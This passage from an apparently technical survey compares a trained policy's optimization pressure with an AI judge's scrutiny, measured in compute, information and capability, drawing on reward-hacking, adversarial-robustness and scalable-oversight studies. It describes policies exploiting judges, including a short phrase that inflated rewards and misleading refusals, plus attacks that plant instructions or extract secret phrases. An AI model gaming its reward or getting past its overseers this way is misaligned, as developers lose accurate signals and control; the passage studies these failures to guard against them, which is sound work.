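Kenton and colleagues also tested how much of a critic's knowledge reaches the judge. They froze the solutions and trained a critic with the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when trained to bring the frozen judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed them. A critique can identify the decisive error and still add little scrutiny if the judge doesn't act on it.

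## Comparing the two sides in compute

Larger judges, longer reasoning, extra votes and critics all need more computation, and so do additional rollouts and policy updates. Arithmetic operations are therefore an obvious candidate for a common unit.

### Operations per rollout

A language model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N, because calculating how to change the parameters adds another 4N. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses these approximations to compare attackers' compute with defenders'. The approximations leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which matters in very long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token,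 N should count only those in use.

Suppose a policy with $N_p$ parameters produces a rollout of ℓ tokens, including the prompt, and trains on it once. A judge with $N_j$ parameters reads r tokens and writes t tokens for each of k verdicts. The ratio of policy compute to judging compute is

$$R=\frac{2N_p\ell+6N_p\ell}{2N_j\,k(r+t)}=\frac{4N_p\ell}{N_j\,k(r+t)}$$

With one verdict and equal token counts, R is simply four times the ratio of the parameter counts.

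The formula's result depends on what researchers count. *DUET* (2026) says that generating rollouts uses the most resources in a training step, while *sGPO* (2026) emphasizes that updates need far more operations per token than generation does. By the approximations above, updates take three times as many operations. Generation can still take longer, because the policy writes one token at a time but can process a whole answer at once during an update. A ratio in hours can therefore differ a lot from a ratio in operations. A KL penalty adds another $2N_p\ell$ operations, since the starting policy has to process each answer too.

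Discarded samples are harder to classify. In best-of-n, the system discards n − 1 of the n answers, but generating them is how it applies pressure. In GRPO, groups whose rollouts all get the same reward add no pressure but can use a lot of compute. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) found that rollouts were longest in groups where every answer failed, so abandoning such groups after a short probe saved a disproportionate number of tokens.

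Repeated verdicts take less compute if the software stores the judge's processing of the answer and reuses it. Eight verdicts from a 4-billion-parameter judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 1,000 per verdict take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations without reuse and 7.6 × 10¹³ with it. Reuse therefore roughly halves the measured scrutiny, although the reward stays the same.

### Two judges in operations

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes a 700-token answer to a 300-token prompt, and one of the judges that Liu and colleagues trained scores it. The judge's instructions add 500 tokens, so it reads 1,500. Assume also that the reasoning judge writes 1,000 tokens, close to the average of 982 that Liu and colleagues measured for their 8-billion-parameter judge at high effort. The other lengths are invented.

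| Per rollout | 14B judge, no reasoning | 4B judge, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the judge reads | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Tokens the judge writes | 1 | 1,000 |
| Judging operations | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹³ |
| Generation operations | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Update operations | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 4.8 × 10¹³ |
| Policy-to-judge ratio R | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge uses about half as much compute as the 14-billion-parameter judge, so if R determined when exploitation starts, the policy trained against the reasoning judge should have started exploiting it sooner. But gold scores kept rising under the reasoning judge, at least partly through misleading refusals, while under the larger judge they rose and then fell. The refusals show that the smaller judge was not safe, but compute doesn't predict the order of the gold scores.

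Another pair of judges is more closely matched in compute. With the assumed reading length, the 8-billion-parameter judge at high effort uses 4.0 × 10¹³ operations per verdict, about 6% fewer than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet their policies' gold scores also moved in opposite directions. The comparison is confounded because the 8-billion-parameter judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a difference that a count of operations per verdict doesn't capture.

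Measuring in compute also makes large differences in reasoning length look small. From low to high effort, the 8-billion-parameter judge's reasoning grew 23-fold, from 43 to 982 tokens, but its operations per verdict grew only 1.6-fold because it had to read 1,500 tokens either way. Using the limit on reasoning length instead of the actual length can reverse which of two judges appears to use more compute. At its limit of 4,096 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter judge would use 4.5 × 10¹³ operations, more than the 14-billion-parameter judge.

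Liu and colleagues observe that reasoning judges can take at least as much compute as the policy, since the judge has to grade every rollout. In the example, the judge uses more compute than the policy if only generation is counted (2.0 against 1.6), but including updates gives the policy 3.2 times the judge's compute. Measured by hardware, the ratio is 1, because they reserved 32 GPUs for training the policy and another 32 for running the reasoning judge.

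### The case for a critical ratio

The argument that exploitation begins at some fixed ratio of policy compute to judging compute assumes that both sides can be measured in operations, that more operations produce more optimization pressure or more scrutiny, and that the rates at which they do so are stable.

Optimization pressure and judge scrutiny can both be converted to compute, as long as everyone uses the same conventions. It is less clear that more operations produce more pressure. Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy needed five times as many operations per token as their 1.2-billion one, yet it moved less far in KL over the same number of steps. Raising the learning rate moves the policy further without adding operations.

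How developers divide the compute also matters. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics with GRPO, keeping total compute roughly constant while varying the share used for updates rather than for generating or scoring rollouts. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of the compute for updates when simple rules supplied the reward, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the steps of each solution. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share doesn't mean the policy trained with the judge needed less learning, because the judge's compute came out of the same total.

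On held-out problems, the setting with the most updates had or tied for the highest accuracy under every type of reward. The best accuracies ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 problems, and the experiment used few random seeds, so it can't establish which reward or split is best. The results still support Wilhelm and Kao's recommendation to report generation, updates and scoring separately.

More judging compute doesn't reliably increase scrutiny either. Each added vote helps less when the votes' errors are correlated, and some of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested accepted more junk responses when they used reasoning and voting.

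Even for pressure alone, the KL gained from extra compute depends on the optimization method. Ten times the compute adds only about 2.3 nats of KL in best-of-n once n is large, but it multiplies KL by about a hundred in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Each additional nat therefore takes more compute than the last in best-of-n, and less in this form of reinforcement learning.

Suppose, even so, that pressure is $aC_p^{\alpha}$ and scrutiny is $bC_j^{\beta}$, where $C_p$ and $C_j$ are policy and judging compute, and that exploitation begins when the two are equal. The policy compute at onset is then

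$$C_p^*=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C_j^{\beta/\alpha}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope β/α. A single critical ratio exists only if the slope is 1, and it transfers to other models only if they have the same line. With a slope of 0.5, a hundred times as much judging compute would allow only ten times as much policy compute before onset, so the critical ratio would fall to a tenth.

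### Measurements from adversarial robustness

Research on adversarial robustness comes closest to measuring such lines. In these studies, an attacker alters a model's input to make the model fail, and researchers vary the resources of the attacker and the defender.

Howe and colleagues (2025; first version 2024) turned open models into classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam. They then used adversarial training, which means they repeatedly attacked the classifiers with altered inputs and trained them on those inputs. For each model, they plotted the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender had used for adversarial training, so the attack success rate is the same at every point on a line.

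Every contour had a slope below 1, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their compute. The contours also moved as models got larger, and the attacker needed more compute for the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of large enough models could eventually have the advantage if that trend continues. Both findings count against a constant critical ratio, because the compute ratio that keeps attack success the same changes with the budget and with model size.

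Model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion). On spam, however, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. Compute was also easy to miscount. A software bug had undercounted operations for the largest Pythia model, and Howe and colleagues had to correct the affected plots by hand.

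Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, studied compute that the defender uses while answering, which is closer to what a judge does. They varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, and plotted attack success against the attacker's resources and the model's reasoning compute. On tasks with unambiguous rules, a stronger attacker succeeded more often, but in most cases success fell towards zero with enough extra reasoning. The contours of equal success therefore slope upwards, but they don't give a ratio between the two sides' operations because the attacker's axis shows prompt length, attempts or optimization steps.

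More reasoning did not always stop the attacks. In some tasks, attacks became more successful as reasoning increased from a very low level, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning before it could follow the attacker's pattern. Extra reasoning also helped little when people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer broke the rules, as they often can when judging open-ended writing. On altered images, reasoning improved accuracy but did not bring attack success close to zero.

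Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to make o1-preview break content rules at five levels of reasoning compute. They then tried the prompts that succeeded at each level on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

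Each average is based on about 20 successful prompts. If every attempt at a given level had the same independent chance of success, the standard error would be about 22% of the average. The highest and lowest levels would then differ by about two standard errors, and the middle three would be indistinguishable. The data are reasonable evidence that more reasoning helps, but they are far too imprecise to estimate a slope.

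The amounts of compute used by the two sides aren't independent. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could make o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's replies got shorter as the policy trained. Counting the tokens actually written would capture the change, but a developer could not know the ratio of the two sides' compute before the run.

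### Rates of return across tasks and models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these results held for 12 open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Over that range, QwQ-32B went from ignoring instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time to about 75%, and from keeping a secret phrase from an attacker about 60% of the time to about 80%. If the odds of resisting grow as a power of the token budget, the exponents are about 0.34 and 0.19. More reasoning made almost no difference to how any of the models handled harmful requests. How much reasoning helps therefore depends on the kind of attack, even for a single model.

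Counting failures in the reasoning itself reversed the trend. One 14-billion-parameter model went from about 90% robust to below 20% as its budget increased. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since a longer text has more places to fail. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a failure, a 100-token text would contain at least one failure about 1% of the time, and a 16,000-token text about 80% of the time. The result matters less for judges whose reasoning never reaches the policy, but it would matter if a developer gave the policy that reasoning as written feedback.

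Returns also depend on how robust the model already is. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose that extra compute at answering time helps more when attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. They compared three related models that read images and text, adding compute by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt. The table gives the average number of optimization steps an attacker needed to succeed, at the larger of two limits on how much the attacker could change the image.

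| Earlier adversarial training | No instruction | Instruction five times | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 37.8 |

The same addition to the prompt gave the most robust model about thirty times as much protection as it gave the least robust one. The exact factor is uncertain because the standard errors for the most robust model are about 8 steps, but the difference is large. At the smaller limit on alterations, the lightly trained model gained 8.4 steps instead of 2.5, so the benefit depends on the strength of the attack as well as the defender.

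A second experiment gives weaker support. Asking the three models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on 200 altered images by 6.5, 9.5 and 11 percentage points, in the order of the table. Only the last two gains were significant at the 1% level, but this doesn't show that the gains differ from one another.

### Attacking a fixed model and training a policy

A frozen judge, like the targets in these studies, doesn't change in response to an attack. But a policy differs from the attackers. An attacker typically searches for one input that works, and Howe and colleagues report attack compute per example. A policy updates weights that it uses for every prompt, so a trick it finds on one prompt can spread to others. If finding a trick takes 10¹⁷ operations and the trick works on 10,000 prompts, the search takes only 10¹³ operations per prompt.

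Training also amplifies rare successes. Suppose 2% of a policy's rollouts are exploits that the judge accepts. About 15% of groups of eight rollouts then contain at least one exploit, and GRPO can reinforce it, which makes such exploits more common in later steps. An attack success rate of 2% against a fixed model is therefore not safe for a judge that provides rewards.

In these studies, all of an attacker's compute goes toward causing failures, while some of a policy's compute goes toward learning to answer correctly. The share depends on the reward. For example, training the same policy for the same number of steps with an answer key instead of a judge uses just as much policy compute but leaves very few grading errors to exploit.

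The defender's compute doesn't exactly match judging compute either. Howe and colleagues measure the compute used to train the defender, whereas R includes only the compute the judge uses on each rollout. Liu and colleagues report training times that imply about 800 to 1,500 processor-hours to train a reasoning judge, compared with about 3,800 for a policy. That excludes the compute the gold judge used to label the training data. If ten policies share a judge, each accounts for a tenth of the judge's training compute, but sharing doesn't make the judge easier or harder to fool.

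### Dividing a budget between solutions and verifications

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between generating more solutions to a problem and checking each one more often. The same type of model, with P parameters, did both jobs. If it writes S solutions of T tokens and checks each V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total is

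$$C=2PT\,S(1+\lambda V)$$

In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems, and a version of the model trained to verify solutions scored its work. Choosing the solution with the highest average verification score needed eight times as much compute to match the accuracy of choosing the most common answer. Beating the best result from choosing the most common answer by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. Under the most accurate splits of a compute budget $C$ between generating and verifying solutions, the number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the number of verifications per solution as $C^{0.39}$.

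With a hundred times the budget, the most accurate split therefore uses about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many verifications of each. Verification takes λV times as much compute as generation, so the ratio of verification compute to generation compute also rises sixfold.

That split also does not mark the point where exploitation begins. With a perfect verifier, there are no errors to exploit, but there is still an optimal split, which is to check each solution once and use the rest of the budget to generate more solutions. If a verifier always gives some trick its highest score, every split is vulnerable once a solution contains the trick. The experiments also used a solver with fixed weights, so it could not learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

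How much checking helped also depended on training. Singhi and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to verify needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that an untuned one needed to reach the same accuracy.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) examines how to divide attempts among problems when a verifier confirms each success. The benefit of a better division survived when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. For most accepted answers to be right, the rate of false acceptance has to be well below the share of attempts that are correct. If only 1% of attempts are correct, a verifier that accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones will be right about only 17% of the answers it accepts. Doubling the number of attempts would not raise that percentage, because it would double the accepted errors too.

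## Comparing the two sides in information

A policy needs information about which answers are good before it can favour them. It gets this information from the judge's scores, and the judge gets it from training data or from examining the answer. If the judge's information limits how far a policy can usefully move, the nat is a natural unit for both optimization pressure and the judge's knowledge. Counting information also has an advantage over counting operations, because it gives the judge no credit for reasoning from which it learns nothing about the answer.

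### Bits of observation and bits of optimization

Suppose a policy gives eight answers equally often, and only one of them is good. A policy that always gives the good one has a KL of log 8, or 2.08 nats, from the original. Suppose the judge can only tell that the good answer is among a certain four. A policy that spreads its answers evenly over those four has a KL of 0.69 nats and is right a quarter of the time. A policy that settles on one of the four has a KL of 2.08 nats and, on average, is still right a quarter of the time. The extra 1.39 nats don't make the policy right more often, because the judge has no information about which of the four is good.

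In general, a policy's KL from a starting policy that ignores the judge is an upper limit on how much information from the judge its choices can contain. The actual amount can be lower, because changes such as opening every answer with the same greeting also increase the KL.

Reducing a system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state, is a task related to optimization. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that a controller that gathers *n* bits of information about a system can reduce its entropy by at most *n* bits more than it could without observing. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can turn it over. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty below one bit (0.69 nats). If it looks first, it can always leave the coin heads up, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty.

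Optimization in general has no such fixed exchange rate. For example, a machine might carry out a million-bit instruction only when it comes with the right 50-bit password. Someone who has to guess the password transmits about a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it transmits a million bits.

A short phrase can fool some judges. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the phrase "Thought process:" raised the proxy reward on nearly every prompt, though it takes very little information to specify. Lessons that improve the answers themselves, such as "check the final sum", can take just as little. A theory that limits optimization by the amount of information therefore has to account for facts that apply to many prompts, which Aouad and colleagues exclude by assumption.

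### A limit from pressure and a limit from data

Aouad and colleagues model a fixed universe of possible answers. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The judge is trained on M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the future prompts.

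The starting policy picks a relevant answer without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The optimized policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL from the starting policy can't exceed the budget K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain in gold reward, Δ, satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives separate limits from K and M. For the limit from K, take the joint distribution of rewards, comparisons, prompt and chosen answer. Optimization changes only how the policy chooses the answer, so the KL between the new joint distribution P and the old one Q is at most K. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity f under P is at most this KL plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under Q. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the chosen answer's reward and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, R is normally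 distributed, so the average of $e^f$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Dividing by t gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the limit from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. All the gain must come from answers that are both in the data and relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. Aouad and colleagues then imagine a policy that knows the exact rewards of these answers and picks the best, or an average answer if all of them are below average. Call its gain Z. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most

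$$1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the previous expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t completes the proof.

The quantity log(1 + 2pM) is roughly the number of nats needed to single out one of 2pM answers. It is much smaller than the total information in the data. A comparison carries up to one bit, so 300,000 comparisons could carry 300,000 bits, or about 208,000 nats. Most of that information concerns answers irrelevant to any given prompt, and the rest helps only to choose one answer. In this model, pressure in nats should therefore be compared with the logarithm of the amount of data. A plain ratio of pressure to the judge's total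 information would have no fixed critical value, even though both are in nats.

### How close a policy can come

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that approaches the limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which needs no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The starting policy chooses evenly among the ranked answers that are relevant to the prompt. The optimized policy draws a random subset of these, with at most $e^K$ members, and gives the highest-ranked one. Choosing one of s equally likely answers takes at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. The best of s answers gains about σ√(2 log s) when s is large, and about p√(2M) of the ranked answers are relevant, so for large budgets the gain approaches

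$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

If the comparisons are noisy, ranking answers by the share of their comparisons they win works almost as well once there are enough answers.

For a fixed p and a very large M, log(p√(2M)) is about half of log(2pM), so the construction's gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). Developers miss improvements if it grows more slowly and risk over-optimizing if it grows faster.

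### An example with 300,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons, and each answer is relevant to one prompt in a thousand. Then 2pM = 600, and the data can support at most log 601, or 6.4 nats. The table shows how this limit changes with more data, along with the n at which best-of-n uses that much KL.

| Comparisons M | log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Limit on gain | Best-of-n with that KL |
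|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.58σ | n ≈ 1,600 |
| 600,000 | 7.1 | 3.77σ | n ≈ 3,300 |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 | 4.17σ | n ≈ 16,000 |
| 180,600,000 | 12.8 | 5.06σ | n ≈ 980,000 |

Doubling the data adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the supportable budget. Doubling that budget from 6.4 to 12.8 nats takes about 600 times as much data and raises the limit on the gain by only 41%.

The recommended budget log(pM) is 5.7 nats here, slightly below the upper limit of 6.4, but the construction doesn't show that a policy can make good use of either amount. With 300,000 comparisons, the construction ranks 774 answers, and on average fewer than one of them is relevant to a prompt. The proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which takes 8 million comparisons when p is 0.001. With that many comparisons, the construction supports about 1.4 nats and the upper limit is 9.7, a much larger gap than the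 factor of √2 suggests.

The value of p is also a guess. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts, and they don't estimate it for any dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit would be 8.7 nats if p were 0.01 instead of 0.001, and 4.1 nats if p were 0.0001. The corresponding values of n run from about 165 to about 16,000, a range too wide to help a developer choose when to stop.

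### Testing the logarithm

In the experiments, the 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplied the gold rewards. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers from a separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and grouped them into 300 pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained each size of proxy on ten amounts of data, starting at 600 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

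They also tested exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they added noise that changed 33.6% of the preference labels.

They fitted the peak height with a constant plus a multiple of √log M, and compared this with three other functions of M. The table gives R², the share of variation each fit explains, for four of the ten settings.

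| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and with noisy labels about 95% to 96%. √M and M fit far worse, which is good evidence that the benefit of more data diminishes roughly logarithmically. The evidence for the square root is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M stays within about 4% of its total rise of a straight line in log M, so ten points can barely separate the two. The fits of √log M and log M were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, although √log M fit significantly better for the larger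 proxies with noiseless labels.

The fits also don't test the mechanism. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the proxies' data had more varied questions as well as more comparisons. The test prompts and their answers were all new. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain on new answers, because the judge has no information about answers outside its data. The proxies did well because they generalized, and the theory represents generalization only through p.

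The experiments measure the peak gold reward but not the KL at which it occurs, so they don't test the advice about K, though the same runs could. With p = 0.001, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit from 0.8 to 6.4 nats, so the best n should rise from about 5 to about 1,600. If the best n stayed near 100 throughout, the logarithm would describe the height of the peak but would not work as a stopping rule.

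### Falling or levelling off

Aouad and colleagues plot gold and proxy reward against n for four amounts of data, but they don't say whether gold reward fell after the peak or only levelled off. In their theory it can only level off. The judge in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward. A larger K only adds to the policy's options, so the gold reward of the best policy can't decrease. The theory therefore explains why optimization stops helping, but a decline requires a judge that overestimates the answers it favours.

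Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, adds such a judge. If its overestimates grow quickly enough as the policy moves away from its starting point, the limit on the gold gain becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}-\delta K'$$

where δ measures how fast the overestimates grow, K is the KL of the policy trained on the proxy, and K′ is the KL of a policy trained on the gold reward with the same penalty. If K and K′ are about equal, this limit peaks at K = σ²/(2δ²) and then falls, which is the shape that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. With δ at 0.2σ the peak is at 12.5 nats, and with δ at 0.4σ it is at 3.1.

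This comes closer to predicting when optimization becomes harmful, but finding δ requires gold rewards for the kinds of answers that optimization produces. The upper limit may also peak at a different point from the actual gold reward.

Neither limit dates the onset of exploitation in Wang's sense, which can come long before K reaches log(1 + 2pM).

### Which assumptions matter

Reward tails somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's raise the limit on reward but don't change how K compares with the data. Mroueh shows that the limit σ√(2K) applies whenever the reward's tails under the starting policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that no training algorithm can exceed it. For somewhat heavier tails, the limit becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on the tails. With K = 6.4 and c = 0.5σ, this nearly doubles the limit, from 3.6σ to 6.8σ. The same change applies to both halves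 of Aouad and colleagues' proof, so the two limits still meet where K equals log(1 + 2pM).

Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. The four distributions were not normal, but all were skewed towards low scores, so these few examples show no sign of an unusually heavy upper tail.

Independence matters much more. Suppose an answer's gold reward depends only on its length, which is normally distributed in suitable units, but nobody knows whether longer or shorter answers are better. One comparison between a long answer and a short one shows which is better for every prompt, and best-of-100 then gains 2.51σ. For M = 1, the maximum gain under the formula is 1.48σ, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt. The limit from K still holds, but the limit from M fails because the result of one comparison also applies to answers that the judge has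 never seen.

The formula also leaves out whatever the judge learned before it saw any comparisons. A model prompted to give verdicts has M = 0, so the formula predicts that optimizing against it can't improve the policy. Yet Kenton and colleagues' policy became more accurate under a judge of this kind before its accuracy fell.

The KL budget also suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL for a similar effect. A budget of 6.4 nats, which allows best-of-1,600, might therefore stop a reinforcement learning run while it is still improving. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies and leave testing this to future work.

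### Measuring a prompted judge's information

The measure of knowledge has to work however the judge was made, so that it includes prompted judges. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the mutual information between proxy and true reward, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The paper examines how much mutual information a proxy needs if an agent maximizes that proxy with no limit on pressure.

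Their simplest case assumes that each outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the others and is attainable only in some environments. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, any given outcome is attainable in one environment in a thousand, and the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The proxy then has to carry at least 1.61/0.001, or about 1,610 nats (2,330 bits). The 1.61 is the KL between a 50% and a 1% chance of safety. It is divided by 0.001 because the proxy has to identify safe outcomes for many environments, much as comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' model are wasted on answers irrelevant to the prompt.

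Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a poor proxy can be useful under limited pressure. Under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy carrying no more than that amount and a level of pressure at which the agent does better with the proxy than it could without information. The theorem doesn't specify that level, so it can't be used to calculate a critical ratio.

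Mutual information with the true reward can describe a prompted judge, but reasoning makes it harder to apply. A judge reasons from text it has already read, so strictly speaking the reasoning adds no information beyond what is in the text and the judge's weights. It can, however, increase the information in the verdict. In Wang's example of the children's pictures, the judge that accepted the wrong total had all the information it needed but hadn't done the sum.

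Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its verdict then carries 0.28 nats of information about whether an answer is correct. If reasoning lowers the share of wrong answers accepted to 5%, the verdict carries 0.43 nats, so the reasoning adds 0.15 nats on these answers. If training later leads the policy to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the verdict carries no information, even if the judge writes just as much reasoning.

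The information in one verdict also doesn't limit how much KL the optimizer can reach, because it can use many verdicts. If 1% of answers are correct and a perfect judge accepts exactly those, each verdict carries 0.056 nats on average, because most verdicts are predictable rejections. But sampling until the judge accepts an answer takes about 100 verdicts on average and produces a policy that is always correct, with a KL of 4.6 nats. A conversion would have to account for both the number of verdicts the optimizer uses and the information in each.

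It would be more practical to express reasoning as an equivalent number of comparisons. A researcher could train reward models on different amounts of data and measure the peak gold reward that best-of-n reaches with each one. The researcher could then run a prompted judge on the same prompts with 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens of reasoning and find which reward model each setting matches. If extra reasoning raised the peak from the level of 10,000 comparisons to that of 80,000, it would be worth about log 8, or 2.1 nats, provided that 2pM is already well above 1.

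This conversion would be useful only if judges with the same equivalent M also reached their peaks at the same KL on new prompts and policies. Aouad and colleagues' data can't show whether they would, because their proxies output a score without any reasoning. Even a successful calibration would cover only the kinds of answers the starting policy gives in a few thousand samples, so it could miss rare tricks that training later makes common.

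## Comparing the two sides in capability

A policy that is better than its judge at the task may make mistakes that the judge can't see. Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang calls this the gap account, meaning that exploitation depends on how much the judge and the policy differ in skill. The rival view, the judge account, is that exploitation depends on the judge's errors. Even a weak policy produces many wrong answers, and training reinforces whichever ones the judge accepts, so the policy's skill may matter little.

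Let J and P be the skills of the judge and the policy in the same unit, and suppose that exploitation begins at step t, where

$$\log t = a + bJ - cP$$

Under the gap account, b equals c, so only the difference J − P matters, and one extra point of policy skill cancels one extra point of judge skill. Under the judge account, c is zero, so a developer can learn nothing about onset from the policy's skill. Capability can therefore serve as a common scale only if the gap account is at least roughly right.

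Telling the two accounts apart requires several judges and several policies. Replacing a judge with a weaker one lowers J and J − P by the same amount, so both accounts predict earlier exploitation. Kenton and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits a weakened judge faster therefore supports both accounts equally.

### Elo ratings and oversight games

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn win rates into differences in skill. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied them to games between an overseer, the Guard, and a model trying to get past it, the Houdini. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

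$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives the stronger side 10 wins in 11. The Guard's odds of winning are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{10^{E_G/400}}{10^{E_H/400}}$$

so a difference in Elo is really a ratio of two strengths, with an even contest when the ratio is 1. This is the form that a common scale for pressure and scrutiny would ideally take.

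However, a rating describes skill at one game in one role. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. To predict these from general skill, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They model skill at a game as a piecewise-linear function of the general rating g:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

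Below $g_1$, a model can't play the game, so small improvements in general skill don't help. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each additional point of general skill adds α points of skill at the game. Above $g_2$, more general skill doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses, where perfect players always draw. A simple counting game showed all three phases. In the four oversight games, the fits were often simpler.

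| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's rating as general skill rises | Houdini's rating as general skill rises |
|---|---|---|---|
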